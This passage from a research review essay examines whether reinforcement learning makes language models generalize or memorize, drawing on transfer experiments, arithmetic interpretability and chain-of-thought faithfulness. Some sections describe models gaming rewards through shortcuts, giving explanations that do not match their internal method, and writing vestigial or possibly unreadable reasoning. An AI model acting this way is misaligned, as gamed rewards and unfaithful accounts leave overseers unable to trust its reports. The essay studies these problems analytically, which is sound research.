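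The researchers' explanation depends on how often guessing succeeds. Suppose f replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, and the last digit with its distance from the first. For the output 22, 16 of the 100 two-digit inputs are correct (20, 31, 42 and so on), so a random guess succeeds about one time in six. If the puzzle had only one solution, a guess would succeed one time in 100. Derivation works on both kinds of puzzle, so it has a larger advantage over guessing on one-solution puzzles. Training favours steps that raise the chance of success, so it should favour derivation more on those puzzles.

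Two other changes also led the model to derive more often, which supports this explanation. Cutting the response limit to 5,000 tokens made long guessing harder, and forbidding certain digits in certain positions left fewer correct answers. Adding more functions of the original kind did not help, even though it provided as many different functions as the mixture did. Extra variety therefore helped in this experiment only when the new tasks made the shortcut fail, which matters for the argument that a large variety of tasks makes a shared method easier to learn than many separate rules.

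Too many one-solution puzzles were also harmful. With three of them for every original puzzle, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with the equal mixture. In a sample of its answers to harder puzzles, 33% had errors in carrying out the method, compared with 24% for the equal mixture. In one answer, it set up six equations correctly, solved the first few, wrote that the others could be solved similarly, and then gave a wrong answer.

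The original failure fits the lookup picture well, since the model's rule for when to use a good procedure was too narrow. The remedy is harder to fit into that picture. All the tests require several inputs, so puzzles with one solution resemble the tests less than the original training puzzles do, yet practising on one-solution puzzles improved the results. The model must have learned something that applied to both kinds of puzzle. But it still failed on about three-quarters of the altered puzzles, so its method was far from general.

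Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal values. For the model trained only on the original puzzles, the classifier beat a baseline that accounted for the function and the type of test, even before the model had written any reasoning. For the model trained on the mixture, the classifier beat the baseline only after the model had gone through the function in its chain of thought. They suggest that the first model may start with a strategy already chosen. That is plausible, but the model reads the whole puzzle before it starts writing, so an early choice could still depend on the problem.

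### Questions about cause and effect

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models probability problems with ten yes-or-no variables. Each problem states which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The questions come in three types, which a medical example can illustrate:

- An association question asks how likely recovery is for a patient who happens to be taking a drug.
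- An intervention question asks how likely recovery is if a doctor makes the patient take it.
- A counterfactual question asks how likely recovery would have been without the drug, for a patient who took it and recovered.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one type (association, intervention or counterfactual) and tested them on all three types. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning that taught the models to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning worked better for the two larger models when the test questions were of a different type from the training questions. When the types were the same, it worked better for these models on association and intervention questions but worse on counterfactual ones. Its advantage was greatest on questions that involved more of the variables.

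Part of this advantage came from letting the model reason. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without any extra training beat the fine-tuned model of the same size. But reinforcement learning also improved the reasoning. The larger models made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation, and they more often removed variables from the calculation one or two at a time instead of writing out one large sum. Both improvements help with more than one type of question, which probably explains why they transferred.

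The smallest model learned nearly the opposite. Before training it tried to calculate but rarely succeeded, and afterwards it mostly gave an answer without calculating. Models of every size had a similar problem with counterfactual questions. One standard way to answer them is to build a second copy of the network of variables to represent the imagined world. Lu and colleagues never saw a model try this in the answers they read, and describing the method in the prompt made little difference. This resembles the earlier result in which models never developed a backward method missing from their fine-tuning data.

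### Schedules and rising sequences

A model can also earn more reward on unfamiliar problems without finding the intended method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two problems with known solution methods, then tested it on lists of lengths not used in training.

In the first problem, the model has to choose as many activities as possible without any overlap. The standard method repeatedly takes the activity that ends first among those that don't overlap with the ones already chosen. Suppose five activities run from 4:48 to 6:14, 6:09 to 7:24, 7:13 to 8:23, 7:29 to 9:28 and 8:24 to 10:18. The method takes the first, third and fifth. In the second problem, the model has to find the longest rising sequence in a list, skipping numbers where necessary. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that sequence is 335, 452, 606.

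At first, the reward depended only on how many activities or numbers the answer contained. On the scheduling problem, the model still became much better at naming the right activities. When the team drew 256 answers to each test problem, the most common schedule was right for 34% of the problems, up from 0.4% before training. On rising sequences, the model became better at giving the length but remained poor at finding the sequence. After a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short answer. When the researchers rewarded it for the correct sequence instead, its most common answer was right for about 42% of the test lists, up from about 8%. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from a reward the model could earn by estimating a length.

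Alam and Rastogi conclude that training often reinforces superficial heuristics, but their evidence is mixed. In the scheduling problem, the trained models often began by listing the activities in order of finishing time. Even the best one got the complete order right in only about 2% of cases, so the list can't have been the basis for most of their correct schedules. However, a model doesn't need a complete ordering, because it can search for the next activity each time it needs one.

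For rising sequences, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the language models' answers from features of the list. The features explained between 74% and 87% of the variation in the trained models' answers, but none of the variation in the untrained model's. However, the features included intermediate results from patience sorting, a correct method for finding the length of the longest rising sequence. They would also predict the answers of a model that was always correct, so this test can't distinguish heuristics from competent reasoning.

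Rewarding only the sorting step produced a more convincing example of a narrow response. The model learned to submit the sorted list as its schedule, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The model recovered when the researchers switched to rewarding correct answers after 10 updates, but when they switched after 30, it did not improve even on its training problems during the remaining 90 updates.

### The claim that reinforcement learning generalizes and imitation memorizes

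These results qualify a well-known claim from early 2025. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model combines four card values to make 24. During training jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rules. The researchers gave each task both as text and as images:

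| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes. Reinforcement learning improved all four results and fine-tuning made all four worse, so the direction of the effect is clear, but most of the difference between the methods comes from the losses under fine-tuning. On the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points, and the model still failed on 85% of the hands. In text navigation, the fine-tuned model failed almost completely, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions when the task no longer allowed them. The lookup picture predicts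 this kind of fixed response.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning usually generalizes better than fine-tuning, but points out that fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can match or beat it in some settings. Models trained with reinforcement learning also don't always adapt to new rules, even when the prompt states them. In Pang and Wang's experiment, the model solved very few of the altered puzzles, although the prompt contained the complete code of the new function.

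### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison across subjects, found evidence against broad transfer. It compared 18 openly released models with the models they were built from, using 16 tests that covered mathematics, programming, and subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on subjects included in their training and lost 3.2 on other subjects.

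The models varied widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects, but eight also got worse within them. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training subjects and account for the whole average loss. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average, partly because of one very large gain. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. On PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, one finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the scoring program probably failed to recognize many of the answers. These developers also used different data and methods, which makes it hard to attribute the changes to reinforcement learning.

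Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They took three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and trained one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on the other tests combined. It also improved at programming, but both it and the copy trained on programming got worse on the knowledge-based tests.

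The researchers attribute this pattern to shared ways of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both require exact sequences of steps, whereas legal and medical questions require more knowledge and interpretation. This explanation seems right for the first two copies. The third is more puzzling because it improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-based subjects it had practised. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about such subjects includes the simpler skills that mathematics needs. But if the model got worse at those subjects, its gain in mathematics probably came from something other than a skill it had learned from them.

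A different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points on the other tests after the same mathematics training. Both gains were statistically significant, so the method does not always reduce ability in other subjects.

### Large gains from unrelated or very small training sets

Some models improve at mathematics by almost the same amount whatever they are trained on. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy received competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another received ordinary conversation prompts, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies.

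| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with preference scores | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Training on the mathematics prompts raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, even though those prompts contained almost no programming. Training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Reasoning errors fell from about 27% of the MATH-500 answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare from the start, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement. But training on mathematics problems with checked answers improved conversation far less than training on conversation prompts did, and it left the science score unchanged. The same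 pattern appeared in a model with eight billion parameters.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, went further and trained models on only eight problems. The table gives their gains in percentage points up to the moment when the training reward levelled off:

| Model | Eight training problems | Gain in mathematics (MATH-500) | Gain in science (SCP-Hard) |
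|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 7.3 | 1.8 |

Eight science problems can't have taught Qwen enough mathematics to raise its score by 32 points. The training must have led it to use abilities it already had, perhaps by making it work through problems more consistently. That counts as transfer, but it is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning teaches general methods. Qwen may also have seen some of the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, because the test had been public for years.

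The results may conflict because the two studies started from models at different stages of training. Yin and colleagues used a base model, which hadn't yet learned to use its abilities reliably, so almost any sensible training could help. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's examples. It had probably already made most of the easy, general gains, leaving mainly those that depend on the subject. If so, the first stage of reinforcement learning should transfer more widely than later stages. In the mathematics run by Hu and colleagues, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere did widen during training, until it levelled off.

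Llama's gains were smaller. When it trained on the eight mathematics problems, its reward levelled off after 55 updates, compared with 170 for Qwen. It had learned to produce the right answers, but often with reasoning that didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues concluded that it was memorizing, and found that it needed at least 512 problems to generalize well. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety didn't cause the memorization.

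To test whether better preparation would help, the team pretrained the base Llama model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After this, training on eight problems improved its results in both mathematics and science. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect, so the worked reasoning was essential. The extra pretraining made the gains larger.

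### Games, puzzles and trivia

Several groups have trained models on games and then tested them on mathematics. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models played games against themselves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Pang and Wang cite it as evidence that strategies such as considering each case separately can carry over from games to mathematics. Their own experiment provides a similar test, since neither of their models practised any mathematics problems:

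| Test | Score before training | Change after the original puzzles (points) | Change after the equal mixture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 0 | +3.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | −3.3 | +6.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | +7.5 | +15.0 |
| MATH-500 | 76.0% | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Minerva | 36.0% | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6% | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Average | 35.1% | +0.8 | +4.7 |

The mixture raised the average score by nearly five points, but almost 90% of that gain came from the three smallest tests, the two AIME contests and AMC. These tests contain about 100 problems in all, and the model solved nine more of them than before. The result is encouraging but could easily change with a different selection of problems.

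The researchers' examples suggest that the two kinds of training strengthened different skills, each of which helped with some mathematics problems. One AIME problem is to find every number base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The model trained on the mixture listed all the divisors of 56 and found that b could be 21 or 49. The model trained only on the original puzzles rearranged the condition, checked only the divisors of 7, and missed 21. But the puzzle-only model was more reliable at long calculations, such as dividing one polynomial by another.

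Training can also improve a model's recall of facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA. It had no access to documents, so it could answer only from what it had already learned. They also fine-tuned a copy on the model's own correct answers and reasoning:

| Question set | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
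|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The gains on the four other sets were smaller than on TriviaQA, and the gain on SimpleQA wasn't statistically significant. Since few of the facts in these sets are likely to appear in the training questions, the model had probably become better at retrieving facts it had already learned.

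How it did so is less clear. *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Columbia University's summary of the same experiment, includes a question about who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*. The original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on the wrong name. The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" almost immediately. In other examples its reasoning was longer than the original model's, as it was on average.

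Models can make this kind of gain without reasoning better. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models had to answer factual questions without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised their scores by about 27% on average relative to the starting level, and the gains carried over between question sets. The training evidently changed how the models retrieved facts, which fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly helps models use knowledge they already have.

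### When transfer appears

A model has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can teach it a method that transfers. If its reasoning almost never earns a reward, training may favour quick guesses instead, as with the smallest model in the study by Lu and colleagues. Worked examples can fix this, at least for Llama in mathematics. The success rate alone is not enough to go on, though, because a model may reach correct answers through reasoning that doesn't support them.

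The training problems must also make shortcuts fail. Variety can do this, but the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. A model would learn less about derivation from a thousand functions where guessing works than from a smaller set that includes some where it fails. Changing what is rewarded can also discourage shortcuts. Asking for a complete sequence instead of its length made guessing less likely to earn a reward, without adding new problems.

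Finally, transfer requires the old and new tasks to share some steps. Mathematics and programming share many, so gains often spread between them. General habits, such as working through every case, may help in almost any subject, but they can't supply a missing legal rule or medical fact. This pattern is more consistent with models learning a collection of reusable procedures than with their learning a list of answers or an ability to reason equally well about everything.

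### Small models and frontier models

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most are far weaker than the best current systems. The researchers also chose some of them because they could show an effect. Pang and Wang tried two other models before settling on theirs. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 27% of the familiar puzzles after training, so its failures on harder ones would have revealed little. Qwen3-4B reached 98% after only 20 updates and was too good for the experiment. Their result therefore shows what can happen when a task is near the limit of a model's ability, but not how often this happens or that a frontier model would fail on the same puzzles.

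The evidence conflicts on whether larger models transfer better. Lu and colleagues found that the gap between practised and unpractised types of question generally shrank as models grew. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subjects they had practised, without a matching gain elsewhere. Lu and colleagues used the same training questions at every size, so their comparison is better evidence about size itself, but it covers only one narrow kind of problem. Neither study included a model with more than 32 billion parameters. *Beyond Reasoning* reports gains in recall for models with up to 72 billion, which suggests that this one benefit extends to larger models.

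The range of training tasks is a more important difference. Most of these experiments used one task or one subject, whereas Beam's developers used nearly a million tasks from many areas. A model trained on hundreds of kinds of problem may learn when to switch methods, which training on one kind does little to teach. Or it may instead learn hundreds of separate habits. None of these studies increased the number of subjects from a few to hundreds while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show which happens.

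Long tasks with many actions add another uncertainty. Pang and Wang ran a small experiment in which a three-billion-parameter model played Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. With ordinary training, the model's success rate rose to 24% and then fell below 10%. When they mixed in smaller levels that it had to solve within two moves of the minimum, the rate climbed to about 30%. This suggests that demanding efficient solutions can help in longer tasks too, but they tested the model on the game it had practised, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

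The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to frontier models than the sizes of the effects. Larger models also learn from rewards that can favour shortcuts, and they also start with abilities from pretraining that a little practice can bring out. But a drop from 90% to 6% on digit puzzles, or a gain of 32 points from eight science problems, depends heavily on the model and the test, so neither number is a sound basis for predicting how a frontier model will handle an unfamiliar task.

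## What the models compute internally

Two models can give the same answers by different methods, so researchers also examine the calculations inside a network. Many of them study neurons, units that each compute one number from the values that reach their layer. They switch off a group of neurons to find out which answers depend on it, or copy internal values from one prompt into another to see how the answer changes. A collection of situation-specific responses and a general method should react differently:

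| Test | Situation-specific responses | General method |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one small part | One kind of question goes wrong | Questions in many subjects go wrong |
| Ask for the same calculation in another subject | Different neurons become active | The same neurons become active |
| Replace an intermediate result | The answer stays the same or becomes nonsense | The answer changes as the method predicts |

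Much of this work is on arithmetic, where researchers know what a correct method would look like.

### From memorized sums to a general method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

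The team worked out the network's method from its parameters:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes 2πka/113, like the position of a clock hand.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar rule for the sine. This gives the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
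4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 30, frequency 14 alone scores the correct answer, 17, at 1 and the wrong answer 25 at 0.998. With all five frequencies counted equally, 17 scores 5, 25 scores about 1.4 and 18 scores about −2. The network performed much worse when the team removed any of the five from its output, and better when they removed everything else.

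The network memorized the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the general method based on angles, but its results on new sums hardly changed. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, as it lost the stored answers. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and the general method needs smaller values than the stored answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched to the general method. This supports the earlier argument that such a penalty can favour compact solutions.

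Training can therefore produce stored answers, a general method, or both at once, and a method that is still forming may not show up in test scores. The experiment is weak evidence about which of these is common in language models, because the network saw the same set of about 3,800 sums thousands of times and its method works only for remainders after division by 113.

A network can also look disorderly because researchers are using the wrong tool. Networks that learned multiplication in the same clock arithmetic seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition, and that the pattern is simple when analysed as addition. For example, when divided by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4. One can therefore multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves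 a remainder of 1, just as 8 does. Failing to find a general method in a network is only weak evidence that it has none.

### Partial rules and shared machinery

Language models seem to do arithmetic by combining many simple heuristics rather than following a single algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found this "bag of heuristics" in four models, mainly by studying Llama3-8B. When the model is given 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The model correctly answers 158 because many of these neurons each make that number slightly more likely.

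The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types. Switching off one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems where it should matter, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but those neurons pushed less strongly towards the correct answer. The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. They note that they chose the categories themselves, and that these models read several digits as a single token, which makes column-by-column addition difficult.

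Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. For 36 + 59, the model used two pathways at the same time:

| Pathway | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
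| Approximate size | Something near 36 and something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the exact answer. The last-digit step is a lookup, because the model has memorized single-digit sums, as most people have.

The model also uses that lookup outside simple sums. The feature for 6 + 9 became active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also became active in an academic citation, where the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The lookup resembles a row in the 200-row addition table,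 and it is general because many calculations can use it.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found even wider sharing in Llama-3.1-8B. To name the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the team copied the relevant internal values from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

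Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same research, explains that these neurons work with remainders. For 6 + 8, some compute the sum's remainder when divided by 2, which is 0, while others compute its remainder when divided by 5 or by 10, which is 4 in both cases. Remainders for larger divisors help to distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. A neuron that responds to even sums would look like an isolated heuristic if studied alone, but here it is part of an orderly method. Some of the rules in the bag of heuristics may therefore belong to methods that the researchers didn't recognize, although neurons that respond to a range such as 150 to 180 are harder to explain this way.

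The month questions also show that a model can score low on unfamiliar problems because it fails at the last step, even when the main calculation carries over. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Llama answered all the month questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of a set with sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues took questions that the model had got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied its internal values from them into addition problems. This produced the correct sum in 63% of attempts, so the model had often calculated the sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into a month (June). The 28 neurons are probably not the whole mechanism, however, because the researchers had to strengthen the features to ten times their usual size to control the model's answers.

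### Planning ahead

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to plan rhymes in advance, whereas a model that only reacted to the text so far would have to find a rhyme when it reached the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words that led up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

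They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits in other models, but *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that even large models seldom plan far ahead, though they often choose a rhyme early. Choosing a word one line in advance is planning, but it is much simpler than planning a project.

A model can also use both a general method and a shortcut to reach the same answer. When Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento, so its answer depended on the intermediate step. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which would not help with a less familiar city.

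### Good predictions without the underlying law

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one idea in several pieces, and entangled if parts that should be independent interfere with each other. A fractured network would have one adder for months and another for weekdays, and if the two were entangled, improving one might damage the other. Llama's shared adder is a counterexample for one simple skill. The paper's main demonstration uses small networks that each draw a single picture, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in language models.

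*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the orbit study that Krishnan cites. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planets until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have needed few examples to predict forces. Instead, its predictions followed a nonsensical formula, which changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. They inferred this from how it adapted to a new task, and did not identify the circuits responsible.

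The original model failed partly because of how the data was presented. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing indicating that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It never learned an accurate map. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would do less harm. This transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces internally.

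Fitting ellipses is a general way to predict orbits, so a model can miss Newton's law without relying on stored cases. A transformer can evidently learn the law in favourable conditions. But the researchers chose those conditions knowing that Newton's law needs only a planet's current and previous positions, and this approach helps little when the law is unknown.

### What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

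None of these studies compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and they mostly concern abilities that come from pretraining. The simplest comparison is to count the parameters that change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters unchanged. The figure was 86% for the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the team repeated two reinforcement learning runs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they obtained models nearly identical to the originals.

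One might conclude that reinforcement learning makes only small, local adjustments, but much of the effect comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each training step tries to move about 99% of the parameters, yet about 99% look unchanged afterwards. Models usually run on numbers in a low-precision format, in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value disappears. For a parameter of 0.01, the smallest visible change is about 0.00004. A typical step is about 0.000003, so the parameter would have to move in the same direction about 13 times before the change showed. (The training software keeps a more precise copy in which the small steps add up.)

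Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted more carefully and found between 36% and 92% of parameters unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger. Rounding alone can't explain their finding that five training runs from the same starting model, on different data, changed overlapping sets of parameters. The researchers attribute the overlap to the structure of the starting model, so it isn't evidence that the five runs taught the same skill.

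Even an exact count of changed parameters would be weak evidence of how general the training was. About 94 billion of the 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek's model changed, although the right-or-wrong results of its training carried at most 5.3 million bits. The number of changed parameters is therefore not a count of learned rules. More changes also don't necessarily mean broader effects. Adjusting Llama's 28 addition neurons could affect its answers about numbers, months, weekdays and hours, while a rule for a single kind of puzzle might involve tiny changes in every layer.

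Finding out what the changed parameters do is more informative. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* examined this for ordinary fine-tuning on the month questions and found that training sharpened number features that Llama already had. Venhoff's steering experiments suggest that reinforcement learning also relies largely on existing mechanisms.

### Whether the chain of thought shows the method

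A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, which is one reason to study its neurons. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but their tracing had found the two pathways instead. The model had probably learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, which is a separate skill from adding.

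That explanation came after the answer and couldn't have influenced it. A chain of thought comes first and can influence the answer, but parts of it may have no effect. Researchers call these parts vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and the reward secretly depends on the applicant's nationality. Early in training, writing about nationality may help the model decide correctly, so the update reinforces that text. Later, the model may learn to decide directly from the application but still write the text. In an informal experiment of this kind, the trained model made mostly the same decisions when it had to answer immediately.

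In Pang and Wang's account of credit, a token that doesn't change the chance of success gets no credit or blame on average. Useless text can therefore survive, because training doesn't discourage the model from writing it. A length penalty, such as the one in Beam's training, should remove some of this text, but it might also lead the model to compress its reasoning until people can't follow it.

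Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes several experiments in which researchers altered the reasoning text itself. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave the right solution. Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling that jogs the memory. He suspects that reasoning models mostly retrieve approximate matches from their training data, which is close to the lookup picture.

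A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could replace written reasoning. A 2025 study of open reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of the models' reasoning steps had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research. He told Quanta Magazine that a well-known Apple result, in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed, was due to a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. This may be right, but it addresses only accuracy and leaves open whether the written steps matter. Bubeck also says that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and cites the published reasoning behind its solution to a famous geometry problem. OpenAI published a rewritten summary of that reasoning, so outsiders can't check his claim against the original text. All the researchers interviewed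 accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

The experiments establish that a chain of thought need not mean what it seems to mean, but not that the text usually has no effect on the answer. If up to 60% of the steps in mathematics problems have little effect, at least 40% have a larger one. Dots give a network more positions at which to calculate, but they can't carry a result from one step to the next. Long calculations have to pass some results through the written tokens, so replacing those tokens with irrelevant text should ruin the answer. The Arizona State result probably depends on a task that the model could solve without relying on the trace's apparent meaning.

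Experimenters who identify a model's strategy from its writing therefore need independent evidence that the model used it. Pang and Wang had such evidence for guessing, because a model that guessed often reached its token limit.

### How strong the internal evidence is

Interpretability tools still miss most of what happens inside a large model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly the successes. They traced the calculations through a simplified replacement for the original network, then checked their main findings on the original. The replacement doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to use. Their examples are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist but can't show how often the model uses them.

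Some parts of language models work across many subjects, but the models also use partial rules and shortcuts even for simple sums, so both extreme views are wrong. The evidence about reinforcement learning is much weaker, because counts of changed parameters don't identify what a model has learned, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it works. Researchers would learn more by tracing one ability in the same model before and after reinforcement learning, then checking whether the same circuit still works on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

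## What newly solved problems and everyday work show

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so no training text can contain it. A model that solves one has, at least for that problem, worked out the answer instead of retrieving a stored one. It may have developed a new method, combined familiar ones, or tried so many possibilities that one of them worked. Several results from 2026 help distinguish these explanations, and they come from much stronger models than those in most controlled experiments.

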